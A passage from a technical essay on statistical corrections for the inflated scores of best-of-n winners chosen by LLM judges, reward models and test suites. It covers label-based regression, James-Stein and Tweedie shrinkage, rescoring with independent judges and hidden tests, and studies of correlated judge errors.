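4. For a new winner, multiply its lead over the prompt's average score by the slope, and add the result to the prompt's average quality.

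For example, suppose one prompt's candidates have scores of 50, 60 and 70 and labels of 56, 58 and 66. Both sets have a mean of 60, so the scores differ from their mean by −10, 0 and 10, and the labels by −4, −2 and 6. The products of these differences add to 100 and the squared score differences add to 200, so the slope is 100/200 = 0.5. With many prompts, one sums each total across all the prompts before dividing.

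The shrinkage factor is the slope from regressing labels on scores. In the running example, regressing scores on labels would instead give a slope of 1, suggesting no shrinkage, because an extra point of quality adds a point to the score. In Landesberg's data, an extra point of score went with 0.40 points of labeled quality, so a winner scoring 20 points above its prompt's average would get credit for 8 of them.

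The number of labels needed is manageable. With perfect labels for 4 candidates on each of 100 prompts, the slope in the running example would have a standard error of about 0.03, which makes a corrected winning score uncertain by 0.7 points. If the labels had an error variance of 30, that uncertainty would rise to 0.9 points. One slope may not suit every kind of prompt, so a developer with enough labels can fit separate slopes for categories such as mathematics and creative writing.

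A new prompt has no labels, so the simplest estimate of its average quality is the average of all its candidates' scores, minus the evaluator's constant bias. With 16 independent candidates, this estimate has a standard deviation of 3.5 points around the true average, but shrinking by half reduces its contribution to the corrected score to 1.8 points. Shrinkage doesn't reduce errors that affect the whole prompt, so if the evaluator overrates every answer by 8 points, the corrected score will also be 8 points too high. A second regression, of prompts' average labels on their average scores, can reduce this kind of error.

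#### Checking the high scorers

The line has to be accurate at the high scores where winners fall, but a random sample contains few candidates there. In the running example, fewer than 4% of candidates score as high as the average best-of-16 winner, so a random sample of 400 labeled candidates would include only about 15 that do.

Labeling extra high scorers fixes this without biasing the slope, provided that candidates are chosen for labeling by score alone and the relationship between score and true value is a straight line. In a 2008 simulation, Senn generated groups of 10 treatments with a known prior and regressed true values on measured values for two sets of 500 treatments, one chosen at random and one containing the treatment with the highest measured value in each group. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20, against a theoretical value of 0.2.

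A direct check is to label the winners for another 100 prompts and compare the average label with the average corrected score. In the running example, the two averages should be within about 1.5 points of each other. A larger gap suggests that the straight line doesn't fit high scorers or that the new prompts differ from the old ones.

### Labeling only past winners

A developer may already have labels for past winners, since those are the answers that people saw. With only one labeled answer per prompt, though, the developer can't compare labels within a prompt. The developer has to fit the regression across winners from different prompts, which gives a different line from a within-prompt regression.

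Suppose again that average quality varies between prompts with a variance of 300, and that the scores capture these differences perfectly. Differences between prompts then contribute 300 to the variance of winning scores, all of it real, and differences in how far the winners lead their rivals contribute about 59, half of it real. The slope is therefore (300 + 29.5) ÷ 359, or 0.92, compared with 0.5 within prompts. Similarly, when Senn gave each group of treatments its own average, the regressions for selected and random cases no longer agreed.

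Winners need an average correction of 12.5 points despite the steep slope. The line passes through the average winner, which scores 85 and has a quality of 72.5, so most of the correction comes from the line's level. A line fitted to random candidates from all prompts has a slope of 0.8 and predicts a quality of 80 for the same score. Each prediction is right for its own group. A random candidate that scores 85 probably comes from an easy prompt, where the average quality is about 75, whereas 85 is a typical score for the winner of 16 on an average prompt.

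The winners' line is the right one when only the winning score was recorded and future winners will come from the same process, with the same evaluator, mix of prompts and number of candidates. It is fitted to the high scores that matter. If policy value is the only target, no regression is needed, because the average label of a random sample of past winners estimates it directly.

The line fitted to past winners fails when the selection process changes. If the developer moves from 16 candidates to 100, the average winning score rises to 95.5. The old line then predicts a quality of 82.1, but the true quality is 77.7. The line fitted within prompts still predicts quality correctly, because it doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

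### How well the normal model describes reward models

The straight line is exact when quality and error are both normal and independent. Gao and colleagues applied this model to reward models in 2022, and Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used it to predict how well a reward model selects from its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer. They solved the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

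pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability ratio) ÷ π

A ratio of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 75%. One could also calculate the ratio from the accuracy if the pairs are random answers to the same prompt and the normal model holds.

To test the prediction, Wen and colleagues trained 10 reward models from the same Llama 3 model, randomly reversing a different share of the human preferences in each one's training data. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and used the others to select answers. Accuracy and best-of-n performance had a correlation of 0.75, but some pairs of models were far from the predicted curve. As selection became stronger, true reward hardly ever fell with one of the standards, but with another it fell for nearly every model, which can't happen under the normal model. Because the standard was always a reward model, the experiment provides little evidence about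 errors relative to human judgment.

Later work has continued to use the normal model without settling whether it is accurate. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) assumes normal errors with the same variance for every answer to a prompt. The model also assumes that quality is normally distributed. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scores used in place of true quality departed systematically from a normal distribution across four prompts with 8,192 responses each, particularly in the tails, where best-of-n winners come from.

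With departures of this kind, expected quality is no longer a straight-line function of the score. Suppose that half the answers are right, with a quality of 70, and half are wrong, with a quality of 50. The mean and variance are still 60 and 100, and a regression on random candidates still has a slope of 0.5. For a score of 85, the regression predicts a quality of 72.5, which is higher than any answer's quality, while the correct expected quality is 69.9.

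Correlation between quality and error is less of a problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the normal model to this case and finds that a positive correlation increases the error's share of the score when quality varies more than error does. A formula that assumes independence would then shrink the score too little. The labeled regression remains correct because its slope is fitted to the observed relationship between labels and scores.

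Errors whose size depends on quality can do much more damage. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if errors are normal but their variance depends on true quality, the quality of the best-of-n winner converges, as candidates are added, to the level where the evaluator is noisiest. If that level is below average, the winner ends up worse than a random candidate. Suppose that in the example above, the errors have a standard deviation of 5 for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. Expected quality is then about 68 at a score of 75 but 57 at a score of 85, so a line fitted mostly to ordinary candidates would slope the wrong way at the highest scores.

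## Estimating the amount of shrinkage from the scores alone

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to estimate the shrinkage factor from the scores themselves. Empirical Bayes does this by applying the posterior mean from the previous section, with the prior's mean and variance estimated from the same scores it shrinks. Noise makes the scores vary more than the underlying qualities do. If we know the variance of the noise, we can subtract it from the variance of the scores and treat the rest as variance in quality.

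For one prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. Have the evaluator score every candidate several times, measure the call noise as before, and divide it by the number of calls per candidate. This is the noise left in a candidate's average score.
2. Calculate the variance of the average scores across candidates.
3. Subtract the noise in step 1 from the variance in step 2, then divide by the variance in step 2. This is the shrinkage factor.
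4. Multiply the winner's lead over the prompt's mean score by the factor, and add the mean back.

Suppose for now that the evaluator in the running example makes no persistent errors, so its error variance of 100 is all call noise, and that it scores each candidate twice. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise variance to 50. The averages have a variance of 150, so the shrinkage factor is (150 − 50)/150, or 0.67. The winner's average score is typically 81.6, which shrinks to 74.4. This is the winner's expected quality, which the developer can calculate without any labels.

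### The James-Stein estimator

The best-known version of this calculation comes from the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein, who published it in 1961. Let n be the number of candidates, E the noise variance of each score, and S the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their mean. The form that shrinks toward the mean is:

corrected score = mean + (1 − (n − 3) × E ÷ S) × (score − mean)

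For example, suppose five candidates score 50, 56, 58, 62 and 74, with a noise variance of 40. Their mean is 60, and the squared differences are 100, 16, 4, 4 and 196, which add up to 320. The factor is 1 − 2 × 40/320 = 0.75, so the winner's 74 becomes 70.5. If the factor is negative, one sets it to zero, and every candidate gets the mean.

The four-step procedure would give a factor of 0.5 here and a corrected score of 67, because it divides S by n − 1 to get the variance. Using n − 3 instead allows for S sometimes being small by chance, which makes E ÷ S very large. If the scores are normally distributed, (n − 3) × E ÷ S equals the error's true share of the variance on average, whereas using n − 1 overestimates it. The choice matters a lot for 5 candidates and much less for 16.

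James and Stein proved that, with at least four candidates, the corrected scores have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true qualities are. Unlike the Bayesian argument, the theorem needs no prior, but it does require independent normal errors with a known, equal variance, and each candidate's error must average zero over repeated measurements.

The guarantee also covers only the total squared error, so individual estimates can get worse. A standard demonstration predicts the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 90 at bats (half of them simulated). The James-Stein estimates had about half the total squared error of the raw averages. The leading player's early average of .345 shrank to .283, and he went on to hit .298, so shrinkage helped. Roberto Clemente, the runner-up, had an early average of .333,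 which shrank to .279, but he went on to hit .346. People who followed baseball knew that Clemente was an exceptional hitter and would not have pooled him with the others. A developer who mixes answers from a strong model and a weak one has the same problem, and should shrink each group toward its own mean.

### Tweedie's formula

James-Stein applies one factor to every score. Tweedie's formula lets the correction depend on the shape of the score distribution. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines it as a remedy for the overestimation of the largest of many estimates, and traces its first publication to Herbert Robbins in 1956. For normal errors with variance E, the formula is:

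expected quality = score + E × slope of the log density of scores at that score

The density of scores, f(s), is an average of normal curves centered on the possible qualities q. The derivative of each curve with respect to s is the curve times (q − s)/E. Averaging over qualities gives f′(s) = f(s) × (expected quality − s)/E, and rearranging this gives the formula. The prior does not appear in it, so we need only E and the distribution of scores.

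In the running example with one call per candidate, the log density at a score of 85 has a slope of −25/200, or −0.125. Multiplying by the error variance of 100 gives a correction of −12.5 and an expected quality of 72.5, as before. With real scores, one has to estimate the slope from counts. Suppose 67 of 10,000 candidates have scores that round to 84 and 52 have scores that round to 86. The estimated slope is then ln(52/67) ÷ 2, or −0.127, and the corrected score is 72.3.

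The formula is most useful when quality isn't normally distributed. In the earlier example, where half the answers had a quality of 70 and half had 50, a straight line gave 72.5 for a score of 85. The formula gives the correct value, 69.9, if the density is known accurately.

That condition is hard to meet at the high scores where winners fall. With counts of 67 and 52, chance variation alone would move the corrected score by about 9 points, so one needs to fit a smooth curve through the counts at all scores. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes this procedure in genetics, where researchers test very many genetic variants at once. It starts by dividing the range of the test statistics into intervals of equal width. Best-of-n selection on one prompt provides far too few scores for this procedure.

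### Persistent error looks like quality

Both methods need the variance of the whole error, but repeated scoring measures only the call noise. In the running example, the true variances are 100 for quality, 60 for persistent error and 40 for call noise. If the judge scores each of the 16 candidates four times, averaging reduces the call noise variance to 10. The averages then have a variance of 100 + 60 + 10 = 170, and the winner's average is typically 83.0.

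The four-step procedure subtracts 10 from 170, shrinks by a factor of 160/170, and gives an estimate of 81.7. The correct factor is 100/170, which gives an expected quality of 73.5. The correction removes only 1.4 of the 9.5 points by which the winner's average was too high. James-Stein and Tweedie's formula do no better if given a noise variance of 10.

A more careful analysis can't fix this, because the scores depend on quality and persistent error only through their sum. With normal distributions, all three cases below would produce exactly the same distribution of scores, however many calls the developer made:

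| Variance of quality | Variance of persistent error | Correct factor | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 0.94 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.59 | 73.5 |
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 60.0 |

Empirical Bayes always reports the first row.

Extra calls make the corrected score slightly less accurate. It is 7.9 points too high with two calls per candidate and 8.1 with four, and it would be 8.4 points too high with unlimited calls. Four more calls to the same judge for the winner would also average about 81.7, so they wouldn't reveal the error.

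Actual judges leave large errors after averaging. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the averages of three calls differed from the human scores by a root-mean-square of 183 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 165 for Nova 2 Lite, on a scale of 0 to 1000. Constant offsets of 30 and 23 points explain very little of this. Some of the difference may be error in the human scores, but repeated calls to the judge would not have revealed the rest.

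With a deterministic reward model, the estimated noise is zero, so empirical Bayes leaves the score alone.

A test suite is a better case, because its tests act as repeated measurements. Suppose several programs' scores average 80% and have a variance of 100 in squared percentage points, and each program faces its own random set of 50 tests. Luck in the choice of tests contributes about 32 of that variance, so the shrinkage factor is 0.68 and a score of 96% shrinks to about 91%. If the programs all face the same tests, 32 is too high, and one has to estimate the noise from the variation left after subtracting each program's average and each test's average. In both cases, the correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tests.

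A developer can combine labels with empirical Bayes. If a labeled sample has shown that the persistent error variance is 60, the developer can subtract 70 rather than 10 from 170 and get the correct factor. The developer can then use new batches of scores to update the estimate of the spread without new labels, as long as the evaluator's errors stay the same size.

### Few candidates, and pooling across prompts

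Even when all the error is call noise, 16 candidates are too few to estimate the factor well. Suppose the judge scores each candidate once, with a known error variance of 100. The correct factor is 0.5. James-Stein factors calculated from 16 scores average 0.5 but have a standard deviation of 0.21, and 90% of them lie between 0.10 and 0.74. For a winner 25 points above the mean, that range gives corrections of about 6 to 22 points.

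The winner's own score also affects the estimate. A very lucky winner increases the spread, which raises the factor and so reduces the shrinkage just when more is needed. If the scores are normal and we ignore the rule about negative factors, James-Stein removes on average (n − 3)/(n − 2) of the winner's overestimate, which is 93% for 16 candidates but only 67% for 5. The four-step procedure removes (n − 1)/(n − 2) of it, which is 107% and 133% in the same cases. Replacing n − 3 with n − 2 in the James-Stein formula would make the winner's correction right on average, though any single correction would still be very uncertain.

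Efron notes that empirical Bayes needs many parallel problems to be effective. For best-of-n, the natural way to get them is to pool prompts. To estimate the variance of scores within a prompt, one subtracts each prompt's mean score from its candidates' scores, adds up the squared differences over all prompts, and divides by the total number of candidates minus the number of prompts. With 100 prompts of 16 candidates each, the shrinkage factor's standard deviation falls from 0.21 to about 0.02, and the uncertainty it adds to a typical winner's corrected score is half a point. Each prompt keeps its own mean, because pooling the means would count differences between easy and hard prompts as differences between candidates.

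Pooling assumes that quality and error vary by the same amount within every prompt. Suppose instead that the variance of quality is 20 on half the prompts, perhaps because each has one obvious answer, and 180 on the other half. The pooled factor is still 0.5, but the correct factors are 0.17 and 0.64. Pooling makes the average winner's corrected score 6.4 points too high on the first kind of prompt and 4.2 points too low on the second. Separate factors for recognizable kinds of prompt would help if each kind had enough prompts.

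### Hybrid shrinkage in online experiments

Companies face a similar problem when they test product changes. In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with a control group. It launches the changes that appear to work, so the measured effects of launched changes are too high on average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction developed at Meta, and a later paper with the same title (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account. Their data come entirely from online experiments, not from AI evaluators.

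Ordinary "global" shrinkage uses one prior variance, τ, estimated from past experiments. The hybrid method multiplies τ by a local factor for each experiment, which depends on the size of that experiment's own measured effect. With the prior mean at zero, as in the authors' usual setting, the local factor is:

local factor = (measured effect² + τ) ÷ 4τ

The adjusted prior variance then goes into the ordinary posterior mean. To see what this does, apply it to a winner's lead over the mean, with τ and the error variance both equal to 100:

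| Measured lead | After global shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Compared with global shrinkage, hybrid shrinkage reduces small leads more and large leads less. Mudd and colleagues prove that the number of points it removes approaches zero as the measured effect grows, and they present this as a way to preserve the strongest signals. With the variances used here, hybrid shrinkage never removes more than 8.9 points. If the normal prior is right, that is too little for the average best-of-16 winner, whose score is 12.5 points too high.

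In simulations with the correct prior, global shrinkage had no bias after selection and the hybrid method did somewhat worse, though still better than the raw estimates. The authors then tried three kinds of wrong prior:

- **Wrong mean.** The analysis assumed an average effect of zero, but the true average was higher. Global shrinkage was better when the discrepancy was small, and hybrid shrinkage when it was large.
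- **Heavy tails.** Very large effects were more common than the normal prior implied. In the extreme case global shrinkage did worse than no correction, while hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates throughout.
- **Hidden selection.** A change had to succeed on two measures, but the analysis used only one. As the correlation between the measures rose, global shrinkage became too strong. The hybrid method had less bias but a larger mean squared error.

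The third case has a close parallel in best-of-n, where a developer might select on a judge's score and a safety filter but correct only the judge's score.

Mudd and colleagues also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and compared each method's estimates from the first run with the results of the second. The mean absolute difference, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage and 1.012 for hybrid shrinkage, which is 21% lower than for the raw estimates. The 90% intervals had a coverage of 92% for the raw estimates and 91% for both shrinkage methods. Selection therefore doesn't seem to have damaged the raw intervals much in this set, so the results are better evidence that shrinkage improves accuracy than that it corrects a severe winner's curse.

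The result is hard to transfer to AI evaluators for two reasons. First, repeating an online experiment measures the effect on new users, whereas calling a judge again repeats its persistent errors. Second, preserving extreme values makes sense when large effects are more common than a normal prior implies. If extreme scores come more often from large evaluator errors than from large effects, hybrid shrinkage will preserve the scores that most need correcting.

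### Applications to judges and reward models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied empirical Bayes to the scores that a judge or reward model gives to individual candidates, although shrinkage is used in self-improvement loops, discussed later. *AGORA* (2026) comes closest. It combines the scores of several LLM judges and estimates the amount of shrinkage from those scores, but it shrinks each judge's influence on the combined result. Its prior pulls the influence of uninformative judges toward zero and barely changes that of informative ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) shrinks its estimates of the items that judges score, but it fixes the strength of the shrinkage in advance, so this isn't empirical Bayes.

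Other corrections for judges rely on labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a straight line from judge scores to human scores, much like the regression in the previous section, and gives a 95% interval for each new item. Its prior for the slope is centered on 1, which means no shrinkage, but is wide enough for a modest number of labels to override it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* handles right-or-wrong verdicts and uses human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. A judge that accepts everything will report 100% accuracy on every repeated call, whatever the true accuracy is.

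## Scoring the winner again on fresh evidence

Shrinkage estimates the winner's quality from existing scores. A developer can instead measure the winner again and report a fresh score, one that was not used to select it. This requires no prior or estimate of the reliability ratio, but the new score must not share the old score's errors.

### When a fresh score is unbiased

A fresh score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality if its error averages zero given that this candidate won. Averaging zero over all candidates isn't enough, since the original evaluator's error did that too. If the new score repeats part of the old error, that part will be positive on average for winners, as it was in the old score.

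With normal distributions, the overestimate that remains in the fresh score is:

remaining overestimate = winner's lead × covariance of old and new errors ÷ variance of old scores

In the running example, the average lead is 25 points and the scores have a variance of 200, so each unit of covariance leaves an eighth of a point. Here are four ways to rescore the average winner, which first scored 85.0:

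| Rescorer | Covariance with the old error | Average fresh score | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same deterministic reward model | 100 | 85.0 | 12.5 |
| Another call to the same LLM judge | 60 | 80.0 | 7.5 |
| A second judge whose persistent error has the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's | 30 | 76.2 | 3.7 |
| An unbiased human rating | 0 | 72.5 | 0 |

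The first row applies when the selecting evaluator was itself a reward model and all its error was persistent. In the second row, the drop from 85 to 80 removes only the inflation due to call noise, so it is a partial correction.

The new evaluator doesn't have to be more accurate than the old one. A crude check with an error variance of 400 would also average 72.5 if it had no constant bias and its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, although any single score would be very uncertain.

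A rater's constant bias still needs a separate check, unless the target is the gain over a baseline and the same rater scores both. Raters also shouldn't see the first score. If they know that a judge gave an answer 85, they may score it closer to 85, which brings back part of the original error.

Rating many winners once estimates the policy value better than rating a few winners many times. In the running example, true quality among winners has a variance of about 65. If each human rating has an error variance of 50, rating 100 winners once each estimates the average with a standard error of 1.1 points. Rating 10 winners ten times each uses the same number of ratings but gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

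### Combining the fresh score with the old one

A single human rating is unbiased but noisy, and the first score still contains information. An evaluator can combine the two by shrinking the first score as before, then weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The average winner's shrunk estimate is 72.5 with a variance of 50. If a human rates it 70, with an error variance of 50, the two estimates get equal weight and the combined estimate is 71.2. Its variance is 25, so the standard deviation falls from 7.1 points to 5.

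Averaging the rating with the raw score of 85 would give 77.5 and put back about half of the overestimate.

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that the fresh error is unrelated to the old one, which isn't true if the second judge shares some of the first judge's errors. Suppose the second judge in the table also has a call noise variance of 40. The average of the two judges' scores then has an error variance of 65, and shrinking that average by a factor of 100/165 gives 72.5 for the average winner. A developer who wrongly treats the judges as independent will get 73.7. That mistake is small here because both methods shrink the scores, and reporting the second judge's 76.2 without shrinking it is a worse one.

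A single human rating also reduces the variance more than any number of extra calls to the same judge could. The human rating reduces it from 50 to 25, while one more call to the judge reduces it to 44 and unlimited calls would reduce it only to 37.5.

### Rescoring several finalists

A developer with some budget left may rescore the best few candidates instead of only the winner, keep the one with the highest second score, and report that score. Reporting it is a mistake because, although the second scores were fresh when the raters gave them, the developer then used them to choose a candidate. The highest second score is therefore too high for the same reason as the highest first score.

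Suppose four finalists all have a first score of 80, and each then has an expected quality of 70 with a variance of 50. A human rates each finalist once, with an error variance of 50. The ratings vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 10, so the highest of the four averages 80.3. On average, half of the amount above 70 reflects real quality and the other half is rating error. The chosen finalist therefore has an expected quality of 75.1, and its rating is too high by an average of 5.1 points, even though every rating was unbiased.

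Rescoring the finalists was still worthwhile because it raised expected quality from 70 to 75.1. The inflated score can be corrected by rating the chosen finalist once more and either reporting only that last rating or combining it with the shrunk estimate of 75.1. The full procedure uses 16 judge calls in the first round, 4 human ratings in the second and 1 in the third. The last rating has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Halving that requires averaging 4 final ratings with independent errors, which brings the total to 8 human ratings.

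With a fixed total of 5 ratings, using all 5 on one finalist picked in advance gives a more precise figure (a standard deviation of 3.2 points) but gives up the 5.1-point gain in quality. I expect most developers would prefer the better answer. Using the same LLM judge for all three rounds takes only 21 calls, but the final score will still contain the judge's persistent error.

A release threshold can also inflate the fresh score, even with only one finalist. Suppose a developer gets one human rating of each winner, releases the answer only if the rating is above 72.5, and reports that rating. About half the winners pass. Their ratings average about 81, but their true quality averages only about 77. The average rating of all the winners, including those the developer held back, is still an unbiased estimate of the policy value.

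### How often judges share errors

A second judge is less useful the more its errors overlap with the first's, and recent measurements are fairly discouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models pick the better of two answers and compared the picks with trusted labels. Their main set of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right much more often (91% to 93% of the time), but their errors were also more correlated, at 0.56.

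Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one.

If score errors in the running example had these correlations, and each judge had a total error variance of 100, the average fresh scores would be:

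| Correlation of total errors | Average fresh score | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 73.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.21 | 75.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 79.5 | 7.0 |

At a correlation of 0.56, using a second judge is hardly better than calling the first one again. The comparison is rough because Hossain and colleagues measured errors in picking between two answers, not errors in scores. Frontier judges also make fewer errors, so the winner's score is less inflated to begin with.

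Mistakes in the labels may explain part of the 0.56. When a label is wrong, judges that answer correctly all disagree with it, so they seem to make the same error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two judges with 92% measured accuracy and independent true errors would show an error correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so label errors mattered less.

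A panel of judges has the same problem. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number is 3.5 for the ten open-weight judges and 1.4 for the three frontier judges. A mixed panel of 11 had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than the frontier judges' (91.5% against 93.3%), so more independent evidence doesn't always make up for weak judges.

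Even a very different kind of evaluator can repeat the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the criteria that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another model of this type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. This is especially relevant to best-of-n because the winner is often a candidate that an evaluator badly overrated.

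The pattern also appears when models answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers served as the key for marking another's, weaker models got inflated marks because the mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct.

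Most judges miss certain flaws. *Time to REFLECT* gave 14 judges pairs of research-agent transcripts that differed only by a planted flaw. For flaws in reasoning, the best judge scored the unflawed version higher in 45.7% of pairs, and the average judge did so in about 20%, with ties counted as failures. Replacing one of these judges with another would still leave many of the flaws undetected.

Shared error is therefore worth measuring on one's own task with the covariance method described earlier, because published agreement rates are a poor substitute. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. Some models' rankings also shifted by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

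Using a separate model for the final score is already common. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with one judge and reported results from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which they used only for evaluation. This is better than reporting the training judge's scores, but in half of their settings the training judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, and the two may well share errors.

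### A best-of-16 experiment with unit tests as the truth

Programming problems let researchers compare a judge's verdict on its winner with an independent result. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Judges accepted or rejected each of the 1,920 programs, and Zhou ran them all on unit tests that the judges never saw. The gap is the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests.

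When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, with one program per problem, it accepted about 47% and 27% passed the tests, a gap of 20 percentage points. With 16 programs per problem, the share it accepted rose to 88% but the share that passed rose only to 29%, so the gap grew to 58.8 points (95% interval: 50.6 to 66.9). Of that gap, 20 points are bias that was present before any selection, and the other 39 come from selection. Subtracting the judge's average bias on unselected programs would therefore remove only about a third of the gap.

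Zhou repeated the selection from the same 1,920 programs with other judges and with two versions of the instructions, one strict and one lenient:

| Judge | Gap with strict prompt (points) | Gap with lenient prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | Not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | 15.5 |

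A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer of its selected programs than passed the tests. For Llama, changing the prompt moved the gap by 83 points, even though the programs and their test results stayed the same. A developer who adds a second judge has to calibrate it with the exact prompt it will use.

Each judge in the table chose its own winners, so these figures don't show how one judge would score another's winner. A smaller check by Zhou comes closer, using about 70 wrong programs from each of three runs. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of them, Gemma 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 25.7%. All three accepted the same 16.4%, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Of the wrong programs that Qwen3-1.7B accepted, about 37% were also accepted by both other judges, compared with the 15% expected from independent errors.

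When the judge had to commit to its own solution before assessing the program, the gap fell from 37.8 points to 22.7 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 63.7 for Qwen3-1.7B. Zhou notes that the smaller model's solutions were mostly wrong. This type of rescoring requires a judge that can solve the problem.

Gaps this large are possible only when most candidates are wrong. Zhou points out that the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 71% here. A stronger program writer would produce fewer wrong answers and so lower that limit.

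### Additional hidden tests for code

New tests can provide fresh evidence about a selected program, but rerunning the old suite can't. In an earlier example, a program passed 96% of its 50 tests, and shrinkage lowered its score to about 91%. On average, such a program would pass about 91% of 50 new tests from the same source, so its new score wouldn't need a shrinkage calculation.

The new tests have to stay hidden until selection is over. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of software patches. Their central distinction is between checks that are visible while a system searches for a patch and evidence reserved for the final assessment. Many coding agents write their own tests and use them to pick a patch, so those tests count as visible checks. Wu and colleagues also warn that hiding a test doesn't make it independent. If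 the same model writes the patch and the test, both can reflect the same misreading of the task.

Most of the evidence on added tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a system writes a patch in response to a problem report from a real software project. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. On such tasks, the extra tests rejected 28.4% of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in the benchmark's Lite version, and 15.7% of 584 in its Verified version. These percentages cover only tasks where the new tests had exposed a weakness, so the rates for the whole benchmark would be lower.

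More tests of the same kind may miss the same behavior again. *SWE-ABS* (2026) addresses this in two stages. It first identifies the code that a patch affects and writes tests to exercise it. It then looks directly for persistent error in the suite by producing wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and writes further tests to reject them.

Hidden tests can also reject correct programs, which makes the fresh score too low. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests that import a function by a specific name that a correct solution doesn't need to use, so many valid solutions fail. OpenAI explains elsewhere that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do.

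One way to look for this problem is to loosen the suspect requirement and grade the same patches again, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) does. The unfixed program must still fail the loosened tests, while the reference solution and every patch that passed before must still pass them. Since loosening any test lets more patches pass, the result also needs a comparison with tasks whose tests seem fair.

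Automatically generated suites often have both faults. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated them on 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution for 59.3% of tasks. Only 9.2% of tasks had a suite that also accepted the correct candidates and rejected the incorrect ones. Reproducing the original bug is therefore not enough to make a new suite's final score trustworthy, and a developer should first try the suite on patches already known to be right or wrong.

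### Human review of patches that pass

Human reviewers can notice problems that no test covers. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them (add them to the project's code). The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

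That conclusion takes into account how strict the reviewers were. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this adjusted scale, the automated pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. The adjusted difference varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

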